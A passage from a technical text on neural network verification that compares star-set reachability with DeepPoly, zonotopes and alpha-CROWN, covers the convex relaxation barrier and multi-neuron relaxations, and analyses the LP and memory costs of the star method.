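The star's interval lies inside DeepPoly's. Back-substitution uses only inequalities that hold at every point of Dₖ₋₁, so the pre-activation is at least L there. The LP minimizes the pre-activation over Sₖ₋₁, a subset of Dₖ₋₁, so its minimum l is at least L. Similarly, u is at most U.

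The star also allows fewer outputs for this neuron. It confines the pair (x, y) to the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between l and u, which is the triangle if the neuron is unstable and a straight segment if it is stable. DeepPoly's region is convex and contains the graph over the wider interval from L to U, so it also contains the star's hull.

Every point of Sₖ therefore satisfies DeepPoly's lines for this neuron. The same holds for the layer's other neurons, so Sₖ is a subset of Dₖ. At the output, the LP again optimizes over the smaller set, so its lower bound is at least as high as DeepPoly's and its upper bound at least as low.

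The proof doesn't use the area rule, so it holds for any λ between 0 and 1 at each neuron. It also covers DeepZ. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a zonotope method of this kind amounts to giving the lower line the same slope as the upper one.

### What goes wrong with estimated bounds

The first step of the induction requires l and u to be at least as tight as L and U. LPs guarantee this, but faster estimates do not.

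Add one more neuron to the example, with output g = ReLU(f). Suppose a program builds the star as before but takes the range of f from interval arithmetic, which gives −0.5 to 1.5. The neuron now appears unstable, and the upper side of its triangle is

g ≤ 1.5(f + 0.5)/2 = 0.75f + 0.375

Since f can be as large as 0.5, the star's upper bound on g is 0.75. DeepPoly has the tighter range of −0.5 to 0.5 for f, so its upper line is g ≤ 0.5f + 0.25. Substituting f ≤ 0.5 gives g ≤ 0.5. The star is now looser than DeepPoly, even though it keeps both lower lines. Computing the star's bounds with LPs would have shown that f is never negative, so the neuron would have been treated as stable and the upper bound on g would have been exact, at 0.5.

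Zonotope estimates can cause the same problem. Suppose the new neuron instead has pre-activation h₁, for which DeepZ gives a range of −0.5 to 1. A star using this range adds a triangle that allows an output of 1/3 when h₁ is 0. DeepPoly's lower bound of 0 shows that the neuron is stable, so its output equals h₁. The star therefore gives a range of 0 to 1/3 for the output minus h₁, while DeepPoly gives exactly 0.

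The proof only needs bounds at least as tight as DeepPoly's. A program could run DeepPoly first, build every triangle from its bounds L and U, and solve LPs only for the final question. The answer would never be looser than DeepPoly's, though it could be looser than the answer from a star with LPs at every layer. Relaxed stars, which a later section covers, replace some of the LPs with estimates, so they lose this guarantee unless the estimates are at least as tight as DeepPoly's.

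Salman and colleagues compare two verifiers that compute intermediate bounds differently. LP-LAST computes them with a fast linear method and solves LPs only for the last layer, while LP-ALL solves LPs for every neuron. With the same triangles and the same intermediate bounds, LP-ALL gives the same ranges as the approximate star.

### NNV's version of DeepPoly

Some published comparisons between the star and DeepPoly use a reimplementation of DeepPoly instead of the original program. Tran and colleagues reimplemented both DeepZ and DeepPoly inside NNV to plot the resulting sets side by side. Their version of DeepPoly, abs-dom, keeps one upper line and one lower line per unstable neuron but does not use back-substitution. According to the 2019 paper, abs-dom finds the neuron ranges by solving linear optimisation problems, as the star does. The running times fit this description, since abs-dom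 and the star both took about six seconds for most of the paper's collision-avoidance checks, while the zonotope took about a tenth of a second or less.

The abs-dom method can therefore be seen as a star with one row missing from each triangle. In the one-input example, it would keep α₂ ≥ 0 and α₂ ≤ 0.5α₁ + 0.5. Minimising α₂ − 0.5α₁ under these rows gives −0.5, at α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the same bound as DeepPoly's.

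Minimising a linear function over the two-line set gives the same bound as DeepPoly's back-substitution if the input set is a box and both methods choose the same lower lines. In the last layer, each output can move between its two lines without affecting the other outputs in that layer. The minimum therefore puts an output on its lower line if its coefficient is positive and on its upper line if its coefficient is negative, and back-substitution makes the same replacements. The same argument applies to each earlier layer until only the inputs remain, and over a box each input goes to one end of its interval. Back-substitution reaches this minimum faster than an LP solver would.

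If the input set is not a box, abs-dom can be tighter than DeepPoly. In the background section's example of a square with one corner cut off, an LP gives an upper bound of 1 on x₁ + x₂, while the separate input intervals give 2.

The choice of lower line could also make abs-dom's bounds differ from DeepPoly's. Tran and colleagues give y ≥ 0 as an example of the line that abs-dom keeps, but do not state a rule for choosing between the two lower lines. If abs-dom follows the area rule, its bounds on a box should match DeepPoly's up to rounding. Its running times are a poor guide to DeepPoly's, because the original DeepPoly solves no LPs.

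### Choosing the slope for each question

Since an LP over DeepPoly's two lines gives nothing new on a box, the star's advantage must come from the lower line that DeepPoly drops. A defender of linear bounds can reply that DeepPoly just chooses its line badly. In the one-input example, a general slope λ gives

f ≥ λx − 0.5x = (λ − 0.5)x

and the minimum over x is −|λ − 0.5|. Both of DeepPoly's permitted slopes give −0.5, but λ = 0.5 gives 0, which is exact. The star's gain therefore disappears if the verifier may choose any slope between 0 and 1.

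For h₁ alone, the lower bound is the minimum of λx, which is −λ, so the best slope is λ = 0. No fixed slope is exact for both f and h₁, so the verifier has to choose λ separately for each expression it bounds.

The number 0.5 also appears in the star's LP, as a weight on a constraint. An LP solver can prove a lower bound by multiplying the constraints by non-negative weights and adding them up. Finding the best weights is a second LP, called the dual, which has the same optimum as the original. In the example, adding half of α₂ ≥ 0 to half of α₂ ≥ α₁ gives α₂ ≥ 0.5α₁, which proves that f ≥ 0. The slope λ is the share of the weight that goes to the side y ≥ x, here α₂ ≥ α₁.

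The same is true of larger networks. Suppose that both methods use the same intermediate bounds and that these bounds hold throughout the star. Minimise a linear function over the star, beginning with the last layer. An output with a negative coefficient goes to its upper side, which leaves no choice of slope. An output with a positive coefficient goes to the lower boundary of the triangle, max(0, x), which is the largest value of λx for any λ between 0 and 1. The LP's optimum is therefore

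min over earlier values of (max over λ of a linear expression)

The expression is linear in the slopes for fixed earlier values, and linear in the earlier values for fixed slopes, so the minimum and maximum can be swapped by von Neumann's minimax theorem. The verifier can therefore choose the slopes first and minimise afterwards without loosening the bound. Fixing the slopes leaves a linear function over the previous layer's star, so the argument can be repeated back to the inputs. With the best slopes, back-substitution gives the same bound as the LP.

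Salman and colleagues prove a more general duality result that covers other activation functions. They also show that an algorithm Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published in 2018 already contained the adjustable slope, as part of a dual LP.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method now called α-CROWN, where α stands for the slope, not for a predicate variable. It extends CROWN, whose bounds are numerically identical to DeepPoly's, according to Salman and colleagues. α-CROWN treats every slope as adjustable. It repeatedly computes the bound and its gradient, then changes the slopes in the direction that improves the bound.

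The one-input example shows how this works. At λ = 0, the worst input is x = 1 and the lower bound on f is −0.5. The gradient with respect to λ is 1, so increasing λ raises the bound, and a step of 0.3 brings it to −0.2. Another such step overshoots to λ = 0.6, where the worst input becomes x = −1 and the bound is −0.1. The gradient now points back towards 0.5. Every slope along the way gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time. (The formula in the paper has a minimum over the slopes for the lower bound and a maximum for the upper bound, which are the wrong way round. Minimising here would select the worst bound, −0.5.)

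Xu and colleagues argue that optimised slopes can beat an LP. Earlier complete verifiers typically computed the intermediate bounds with a fast method, fixed them, and then solved an LP for the output. α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes that determine the intermediate bounds, so it can narrow the triangles while improving the output bound. It can therefore beat an LP that uses fixed, loose triangles.

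α-CROWN cannot give tighter bounds than a star that solves LPs at every layer, whatever slopes it uses. The induction proof still works if the slopes change from one question to the next, because every line λx lies on or below the lower boundary of the triangle. α-CROWN's advantage is speed, since graphics processors can run its calculations for many problems at once. Xu and colleagues report that their complete verifier was about 30 times faster than a basic search that used LPs.

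### What a single star still offers

A star does not depend on the question, so once a program has built it, each new question needs only an LP over the same predicate. Tran and colleagues list this reuse as a benefit of computing the reachable set, and building the set took about 95% of their verification time on average. α-CROWN can also reuse intermediate bounds, but it has to search for new slopes for each expression, and intermediate bounds tuned for one question may not be the best for another.

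The star also handles unsafe regions with several conditions at once. Suppose the example network has both h₁ and f as outputs, and an output is unsafe if h₁ ≥ 0.7 and f ≤ 0.1. The separate ranges, 0 to 1 for h₁ and 0 to 0.5 for f, rule out neither condition. In the star, the row α₂ ≥ α₁ gives

f = α₂ − 0.5α₁ ≥ 0.5α₂ = 0.5h₁

so f is at least 0.35 whenever h₁ is at least 0.7. One LP that includes both unsafe conditions has no solution, which proves the network safe.

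Linear bounds can also prove this, but only if the verifier bounds the right expression. With slope λ = 1, they show that f − 0.5h₁ is never negative, whereas every unsafe output would make it −0.25 or less. The verifier has to find both the coefficient 0.5 and the slope, and searching for them together would mean solving the dual of the star's LP.

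## A small network where the star and DeepPoly are equally loose

In the previous section, the star gave tighter bounds than DeepPoly because it keeps both lower sides of each triangle. This helps only when a bound depends on a lower side. An upper bound on a sum of ReLU outputs depends only on the upper sides, which both methods keep. In this case, both methods can give bounds well above the true maximum.

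### A true maximum of 2 and a bound of 3

This example uses the star already built for z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and adds the two ReLU outputs. The true maximum of the sum is 2. If both pre-activations are positive, the sum is z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the sum equals that pre-activation, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, the sum is 0.

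As the previous section showed, DeepPoly bounds this sum by x₁ + 2, and so by 3. The star keeps the same two upper sides, and its LP also reaches 3, at α = (1, 0, 1.5, 1.5), where the last two entries are the outputs. This point satisfies all ten rows of the predicate, but at the input (1, 0) the network outputs 1 and 1, which sum to 2. α-CROWN can't improve the bound of 3 either, because it adjusts only the slopes of the lower lines. If a sum of 2.5 or more is unsafe, all three methods return "unknown" even though the network is safe.

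Each triangle is exact for its own neuron, in that every point in it is a weighted average of points on the ReLU's graph. At the LP's point, z₁ = 1 and the neuron's output is 1.5. The pair (1, 1.5) is three quarters of (2, 2) plus one quarter of (−2, 0). This is the only such average, because (1, 1.5) lies on the triangle's upper side, which touches the graph only at its two ends. The same is true of the second neuron.

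Averaging could produce both outputs together only if it used inputs at which z₁ and z₂ are both at an end of their range, and no such inputs exist. The sum |z₁| + |z₂| equals twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so it never exceeds 2, and z₂ must be 0 whenever z₁ is 2 or −2. The possible pairs (z₁, z₂) form a diamond, but the algorithm builds the triangles from two separate intervals, which describe the square around the diamond. The star still represents the diamond exactly through α₁ and α₂, but the algorithm doesn't use it to set the triangles' upper sides.

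### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues call the general limit the convex relaxation barrier. If a method relaxes each ReLU separately, using convex constraints on that neuron's input and output over an interval, its bounds cannot be tighter than those of the LP over all the triangles, with every l and u also computed by such LPs. This LP is the LP-ALL verifier from the previous section, so the approximate star gives the tightest bounds the barrier allows, and faster methods of this kind can at best match them.

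Salman and colleagues prove that the dual of the original problem, with the ReLUs left unrelaxed, has the same optimum as the LP with triangles, so it gives no tighter bound. Their proof requires that no two outputs of an activation layer depend on the same pre-activation, which holds for ReLU.

They then measured how much the barrier matters in practice, using networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Solving an LP for every hidden neuron required a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes, and the experiments used more than 22 CPU-years.

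One experiment bounded the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some change of at most ε per pixel. The table gives results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. LP-GREEDY is a fast method that uses one lower and one upper line per neuron. The exact solver had a one-hour time limit, so it gives only a range in some rows.

| Training | ε | Exact solver | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
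|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To have a low LP-GREEDY bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| To have a low LP-GREEDY bound | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

LP-ALL closes about 40% of the gap between LP-GREEDY and the exact solver's upper figure for the normally trained network, and about 26% for the adversarially trained one. The remaining gap is at least 13 percentage points for the normally trained network and 27 for the adversarially trained one. The results differ for networks trained with the relaxation in mind. In the last row, LP-ALL closes almost the whole gap, though that network also misclassifies 39% of unaltered images.

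A second experiment estimated the smallest ε that allows a misclassification, using ten images from each dataset. For MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, the ε values the LP methods could certify were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than those found by an attack. Some of this gap may exist because an attack can miss the smallest successful change.

### Relaxing several neurons together

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each neuron separately. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, by Singh and colleagues, introduced k-ReLU, which relaxes several neurons jointly. Its example uses the same two neurons.

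For a true ReLU output y, the expression 2y − z equals |z|. The diamond's inequality |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2 therefore becomes a linear inequality on the outputs:

2y₁ + 2y₂ − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2

In the star, z₁ + z₂ is 2α₁, so after halving, the new predicate row is

−α₁ + α₃ + α₄ ≤ 1

The sum of the outputs is now at most 1 + α₁, and so at most 2, which is the exact maximum. The row adds no variables and makes the upper sides of both triangles redundant, so the predicate shrinks from ten rows to nine.

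For a larger layer, k-ReLU divides the unstable neurons into groups of k. For each group, it

1. bounds every sum of the group's pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities
2. cuts the resulting region into 2ᵏ pieces, one for each combination of signs, so that every ReLU is linear on each piece
3. computes the convex hull of the pieces, including their outputs, and adds its inequalities to the relaxation.

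A star could get the bounds in step 1 from LPs over its own predicate, and step 3 would add only rows. The joint hull reduces to the triangles if the region from step 1 is the full box given by the separate intervals, and is tighter only if that region is smaller than the box.

Computing the convex hull is the slow step, because its running time can grow exponentially with k. Singh and colleagues compute the hull directly for groups of two or three neurons. For groups of five, they combine the hulls of all the three-neuron subsets.

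The verifier kPoly combines k-ReLU with DeepPoly. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the volume of the box around the outputs fell from 4.5 × 10¹⁴ when neurons were relaxed one at a time to 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with triples. The number of proofs increased less sharply. On the first 100 test regions for a small convolutional network, kPoly proved 20 safe with single neurons and 35 with joint relaxation. It proved 34 with randomly grouped neurons, so the choice of groups made little difference there.

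Relaxing only a few neurons jointly takes less computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) choose these neurons with heuristics that verifiers already use to decide which neuron to split. With this method added, the Marabou verifier solved 49% more queries on fully connected MNIST networks, with a 17% lower running time.

### Relaxing one neuron over all its inputs

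A relaxation can also pass the barrier while handling one neuron at a time. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues do this in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* by taking the convex hull of a neuron's output together with all the inputs to its weighted sum, whereas the triangle uses only the sum.

In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 + x₂. Since 1 + x₂ is also never negative, it is an upper bound on ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Similar reasoning gives two upper bounds for each neuron:

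α₃ ≤ 1 + α₁, α₃ ≤ 1 + α₂

α₄ ≤ 1 + α₁, α₄ ≤ 1 − α₂

Adding α₃ ≤ 1 + α₂ to α₄ ≤ 1 − α₂ gives α₃ + α₄ ≤ 2, which is again exact. The upper side of each neuron's triangle is the average of that neuron's two bounds, so the star would replace each upper side with two rows, for a total of twelve, and again need no new variables.

The general inequality, for a neuron with positive weights wᵢ and inputs xᵢ between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, is

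y ≤ Σᵢ∈I wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I)(xₕ − Lₕ)/(Uₕ − Lₕ)

Here I is a set of inputs, and ℓ(I) is the pre-activation when the inputs in I take their lowest values and the others take their highest. There is one inequality for each pair of a set I and an input h outside it such that ℓ(I) is not negative but becomes negative when h also takes its lowest value. For an input with a negative weight, L and U swap roles. Together with the two lower sides and the input box, these inequalities describe the convex hull exactly.

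A neuron with 20 inputs can have about 1.8 million of these inequalities, but a verifier does not need to list them. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the inequality that a given point violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs. A star-based verifier could solve its LP, add the inequalities that the solution violates, and solve again. The same paper also describes a faster method based on back-substitution, which verified more cases than the LP over all the triangles.

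Neither approach is always better than the other. In the example, the k-ReLU row implies all four of the new bounds, and it is strictly tighter at some inputs. At (0, 0) it limits the sum to 1, while the four bounds allow 2. The opposite happens with

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

for inputs between 0 and 1. There is only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU has nothing to group it with and falls back on the triangle, which gives an upper bound of 1.5. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use this case to show the value of including a neuron's other inputs. The bound ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ gives the correct maximum of 1.

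### Which functions allow exact bounds

A relaxation may be exact on one network and loose on another that computes the same function. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* which functions have at least one network that a relaxation bounds exactly on every input box.

For the triangle relaxation, every convex piecewise linear function of one variable has such a network. The one-input network in the previous section, which computes |x|/2, is an example. With two inputs, even max(x₁, x₂) has no such network of any size.

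The qualifier "every input box" is needed because we can make the star's upper bound exact on a single box. On the square from 0 to 1, we can replace the max network's output f with 1 − ReLU(1 − f). This computes the same function there, because f never exceeds 1, but it lowers the star's upper bound from 1.5 to the true maximum of 1. If both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, however, the star's upper bound on f is 0.75, so the added neuron is stable and the bound stays at 0.75, while the true maximum is 0.5.

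Mao and colleagues prove that even the tightest possible joint relaxation of a whole layer, the convex hull of its input-output pairs, can be loose. For any input polytope with more than one point and any error T, this relaxation gives some ReLU network a lower bound at least T below its true minimum.

Their construction is small enough to check. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

u₁ = ReLU(x + 1), u₂ = ReLU(x), f = 2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − 0.5|

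where further ReLUs compute the absolute values. The pair (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1), and f is never below 1 on this path. But any convex region containing the path also contains (1, 0.5), the midpoint of its two ends, where f is 0. Multiplying f by T makes the error T.

Mao and colleagues prove that the same result holds when several layers are relaxed jointly, for any fixed fraction below 100% of the network's layers. Their proof inserts layers that do nothing between the two parts of the network. They formalised their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

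They also show that, for any network and input polytope, an equivalent network exists that the whole-layer relaxation bounds exactly. They contrast this with the result on max, but the two results hold under different conditions. Their construction clips the output to its true range on one given input set, which requires knowing the exact bounds in advance. The same clipping works for triangles, as the square from 0 to 1 showed. The two relaxations still differ on max, because the inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues bound x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) exactly on every box.

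For narrower classes of network, a relaxation can be exact without any rewriting. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, prove this for a relaxation based on sums of squares of polynomials. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and a box of inputs, under these conditions:

- Each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other unstable neuron.
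- The shared inputs affect both neurons through the same weighted sum, up to scaling.
- Whatever the shared inputs are, each neuron's remaining inputs can make its pre-activation either positive or negative.

The theorem also places a condition on the quantity being maximised. It does not cover the two-neuron example, because the neurons take different weighted sums, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, of the same inputs. A star also could not adopt this relaxation by adding rows, because the relaxation's constraints are not linear.

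## What the added variables cost

The approximate star keeps every predicate variable, so by the last layer each LP can contain a variable for every unstable neuron in earlier layers. DeepPoly and zonotopes solve no LPs, so most of the star's extra running time comes from the number and size of its LPs.

### Counting variables, constraints and LPs

Suppose the input star has m₀ variables and n₀ constraints, and the network has K unstable neurons. Each of them adds one variable and three constraints, so the final predicate has

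m₀ + K variables and n₀ + 3K constraints

K is at most N, the total number of neurons. Setting K = N gives the worst case that Tran and colleagues state in the 2019 star paper.

The algorithm solves two LPs per neuron, for a total of 2N. The count depends on N instead of K because the algorithm must compute a neuron's range to determine whether the neuron is stable. Faster tests can first determine whether many neurons are stable, as the next section explains. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, a 2026 paper on optimisation problems that contain trained networks, gives the same count and describes the method as scaling badly to deep and large networks.

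The aircraft collision-avoidance experiments used networks with 5 inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. For a network of this size, a box of inputs needs 5 variables and 10 constraints. If all 300 neurons are unstable, the final star has 305 variables and 910 constraints, and the algorithm solves 600 LPs. The table shows the size of the LPs in each layer, assuming the program finds all of a layer's ranges before adding that layer's variables.

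| Stage | LPs | Variables in each LP | Constraints in each LP | Entries in the constraint matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 100 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Layer 2 | 100 | 55 | 160 | 8,800 |
| Layer 3 | 100 | 105 | 310 | 32,550 |
| Layer 4 | 100 | 155 | 460 | 71,300 |
| Layer 5 | 100 | 205 | 610 | 125,050 |
| Layer 6 | 100 | 255 | 760 | 193,800 |
| Final safety check | at least 1 | 305 | 910, plus the unsafe set's | 277,550 or more |

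The first layer's 100 LPs are unnecessary because the zonotope formula gives exact ranges over a box. If only 60 of the 300 neurons are unstable, the final star shrinks to 65 variables and 190 constraints, but the number of LPs stays at 600.

For comparison, an exact star in this network has at most 5 variables and 310 constraints, though there may be an enormous number of them.

Total LP time grows faster than the network. If a fixed share of the neurons is unstable, doubling the number of layers doubles both the number of LPs and their average size. If the time for one LP grew with the square of its number of variables, doubling the depth would multiply the total time by about eight. The real exponent depends on the solver and the network. Tran and colleagues observed that LPs take longer in later layers as the constraints accumulate.

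For images, the number of LPs is a problem even when each one is fast. In their ImageStar paper, Tran and colleagues consider a set of 224 × 224 images with 32 channels. Each image has about 1.6 million values, so the set needs 3.2 million LPs, two per value. At 0.01 seconds each, they would take almost nine hours, which Tran and colleagues round to ten.

In convolutional networks, the analysis can also add variables at max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small patch of an image. Where more than one pixel in a patch could be the largest, the ImageStar method adds a variable for the maximum. For a 2 × 2 patch, it adds five constraints, which require the new variable to be at least as large as each of the four pixels and no larger than their highest upper bound.

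### Memory

A star needs memory mainly for its basis matrix V and its constraint matrix C. If a layer has w neurons and each number takes 8 bytes, the sizes are

V: 8w(m₀ + K) bytes

C: 8(n₀ + 3K)(m₀ + K) bytes

where K now counts the unstable neurons so far. Both matrices have one column per variable, so the one with more rows is larger. The basis matrix dominates in wide layers with few unstable neurons, and the constraint matrix dominates once 3K exceeds the layer's width. In the collision-avoidance network, the final basis matrix takes at most 0.12 MB and the constraint matrix 2.2 MB, so memory is not a concern.

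Memory quickly becomes a problem for large image classifiers. In VGG19, a 19-layer network, the second convolutional layer receives a set of size 224 × 224 × 64, which has 3.2 million values. Tran and colleagues calculate that 100 unstable neurons in the first ReLU layer would require about 2.4 GB for the basis, counting a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes (2.6 GB if a gigabyte is a billion bytes, as it is below). The 300 new constraints take only about 0.24 MB. If 1% of the layer's neurons were unstable, the basis would need more than 800 GB.

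In a network with 784 inputs and ten layers of 1,000 neurons, the constraints can take much more memory than the basis matrix. If all 10,000 neurons are unstable, the predicate has 10,784 variables and 30,000 triangle constraints. Those constraints take 2.6 GB in a dense matrix, which stores every entry including the zeros, while the last layer's basis matrix takes less than 0.1 GB.

Most entries in this constraint matrix are zero. After a layer in which every neuron is unstable, the star's coordinates depend only on that layer's new variables, so the next layer's triangles involve those 1,000 variables and none from earlier layers. About 19.6 million of the 324 million entries are non-zero. A sparse matrix stores only these, at about 12 bytes each (8 for the value and 4 for its column number), or 0.24 GB in total.

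Stable neurons can reduce the memory saved by sparse storage. A neuron that is always active keeps its old coefficients, so it carries dependencies on earlier variables into the next layer. If every layer has enough such neurons, each triangle can involve all the variables from earlier layers, and the sparse matrix grows to about 1.3 GB.

The basis of an ImageStar is also sparse at first, because each variable added for an unstable neuron brings a new basis image with a single non-zero value. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 filters spreads this to at most 576 non-zero values out of 3.2 million. The 100 basis images from the VGG19 example would then take less than 1 MB in sparse form. Later convolutions spread the values further.

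*StarV* (2025), by Tran, Choi and colleagues, uses this idea in a Python verification tool. Its SparseImageStar flattens the basis images into the columns of a sparse matrix and performs convolutions without converting them back into images. With 20 altered pixels on VGG16, a slightly smaller relative of VGG19, it used at most 39 MB, compared with 590 MB for dense ImageStars.

They also varied the number of altered pixels from 200 to 3,000, changing each pixel by at most 0.001/255. Dense ImageStars ran out of memory every time on a computer with about 126 GB. The table gives the results for the faster of StarV's two sparse formats.

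| Altered pixels | Variables in the final star | Verification time | Time per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 358 | 643 s | 1.8 s |
| 400 | 642 | 1,089 s | 1.7 s |
| 1,000 | 1,613 | 2,512 s | 1.6 s |
| 3,000 | 4,871 | 7,709 s | 1.6 s |

The total time is almost proportional to the number of variables, so it grows much more slowly than the cubic rate in the illustration above. But these times cover the whole verification, including the convolutions, so they do not show how the time for a single LP grows. The change per pixel is also tiny. If each altered pixel contributes one input variable, the layers added only 1,871 variables in the largest case, although VGG16 has over 13 million neurons. A larger change would make more neurons unstable and could make the time rise more steeply with the number of variables.

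Sparse storage has some overhead and does not always save time. On the largest of three small MNIST networks, StarV's dense ImageStars were faster than its sparse ones in all nine settings.

StarV can also remove old predicate variables when it analyzes recurrent networks, which process sequences. This keeps the star small but loses dependencies. StarV proved the fewest cases robust when it combined this removal with estimated ranges, and the most when it used LPs.

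### The same network without LPs

DeepPoly's back-substitution consists mostly of matrix products. To bound layer 6 of the collision-avoidance network, it multiplies the layer's 50 × 50 weight matrix by the weight matrix of each earlier layer in turn, rescaling the coefficients between products. It does this once for the upper bounds and once for the lower bounds. Bounding all six layers takes about 2.6 million multiplications.

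Solving a single LP can take as many multiplications as the whole DeepPoly analysis. The constraint matrix of one LP in layer 6 has 193,800 entries, so a dense solver would reach that total in about 14 passes over the matrix. Only about 21,000 of the entries are non-zero, so a sparse solver would reach it in about 120 passes. Layer 6 alone has 100 of these LPs.

DeepPoly needs only two linear bounds for each neuron, however many unstable neurons came before. Its temporary coefficient matrices can still be very large, because bounding a whole layer at once requires a row for every neuron in that layer. In the StarV experiments on VGG16, DeepPoly ran out of memory in all four settings.

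A zonotope also accumulates variables, so DeepZ's basis matrix has as many columns as the star's if both methods find the same neurons unstable, but a zonotope has no constraint matrix. If all 300 neurons in the example are unstable, DeepZ needs 39,000 additions to compute the ranges and about 1.9 million multiplications for the affine maps. The star method needs the same affine maps, so nearly all of the difference in computation comes from its LPs.

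The zonotope's basis is usually denser than the star's because, at an unstable neuron, DeepZ keeps the old row of V, scaled by λ, whereas the star replaces it with a single 1. DeepZ's looser bounds can also make more neurons appear unstable, and each of these adds another column. In one MNIST test in the ImageStar paper, NNV's version of the zonotope method took 93 seconds and the star took 0.74 seconds. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to the many variables that the zonotope method introduced. They also found that the original DeepZ program was faster than the star on large input sets, so the 93 seconds may partly reflect NNV's implementation.

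### Why a larger input set costs more

DeepPoly does about the same work for a small box as for a large one, because the network determines the sizes of its matrices. The work for the star depends on K, which usually rises with the size of the input set.

For example, let an input x between −r and r feed 21 neurons with pre-activations x + t, where t = −1, −0.9, …, 1. A neuron is unstable if t lies strictly between −r and r, so 5 neurons are unstable when r = 0.25 and 11 when r = 0.55. The larger input set therefore adds 11 variables and 33 constraints, compared with 5 and 15 for the smaller one, and every LP in later layers includes them.

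Enlarging the input set cannot reduce K if the star's ranges are computed with LPs. The star for the larger set contains the star for the smaller one at every layer, by the same argument used to compare the star with DeepPoly, so any neuron that is unstable for the smaller set is also unstable for the larger one.

In the NNV3 paper, Tumlin and colleagues measured the effect on a small residual network for MNIST. As the allowed change per pixel increased from 1/255 to 8/255, the running time of a relaxed star, which solves only some of the LPs, rose from 6.1 to 34.9 seconds. A MathWorks implementation of DeepPoly took 10.3 to 10.4 seconds throughout. Both methods verified all 25 images at every level, so the star was the better choice for the two smaller changes and DeepPoly for the two larger ones.

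Each altered pixel also adds a variable to the input star. Other kinds of uncertainty add variables too. NNV3 can verify a network whose weights may vary slightly, for example because of rounding, but Tumlin and colleagues report that varying the weights of wide layers greatly increases the number of variables and the LP times in later layers.

The 2020 ImageStar paper calls the size of the input set the most important factor in a verifier's performance. It argues that all existing methods, including its own, scale to large networks only when the input set is small. StarV's later VGG16 results follow the same pattern, with many altered pixels but very small changes to each.

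### Solving the LPs on graphics processors

DeepPoly and its relatives are well suited to graphics processors (GPUs) because GPUs perform large matrix products quickly. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) compares two such tools. Some runs timed out on an ordinary processor, but both tools finished every run on a GPU.

Star tools have mostly stayed on CPUs. According to Ladner and colleagues, all of NNV's methods in the 2026 competition ran on CPUs except a sampling method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. *Fit-LRP* (2026) describes a verifier that uses LPs to optimise its final bounds, and reports that this verifier can beat GPU-based searches on some of the hardest problems. It also says that combining GPU-computed intermediate bounds with LPs solved on CPUs is an obstacle to verifying larger systems.

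Newer LP solvers may remove part of this obstacle. Many use the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which repeatedly updates its estimate of the variables and a weight for each constraint by multiplying by the constraint matrix and its transpose. These products are PDHG's main computational work, according to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025), and a GPU can perform them in parallel.

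On a single large LP, GPU solvers can be only modestly faster than a good conventional solver. In *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025), the fastest GPU solver was 1.4 times as fast as Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on one set of benchmarks and 1.9 times as fast on another. The star method instead has to solve many smaller LPs.

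Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026), in *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*, solve many related LPs at once, for example to find the minimum and maximum of every variable under the same constraints. The 2n LPs of a star layer have the same structure, since they share C and d and differ only in the objective, which is Vᵢα or −Vᵢα for neuron i. The solver can store the current estimates for all the LPs as columns of one matrix and update them together.

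Batching the LPs uses a GPU much more efficiently. In a timing test by Blin and colleagues, the products took about 0.03 milliseconds whether the matrix had 32 columns or 512, and the time rose only beyond that. All 100 LPs from one layer of the collision-avoidance network would fit into a single batch. However, when only the objective changes, the solution of one LP still satisfies all the constraints of the next, so a conventional solver can start from there and may need only a few more steps.

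PDHG's answers are approximate, which could make a verifier unsound. If the solver stops slightly short of the true maximum, the reported upper bound is too low. The verifier can avoid this by using the constraint weights instead of the estimated solution. For any non-negative weights y,

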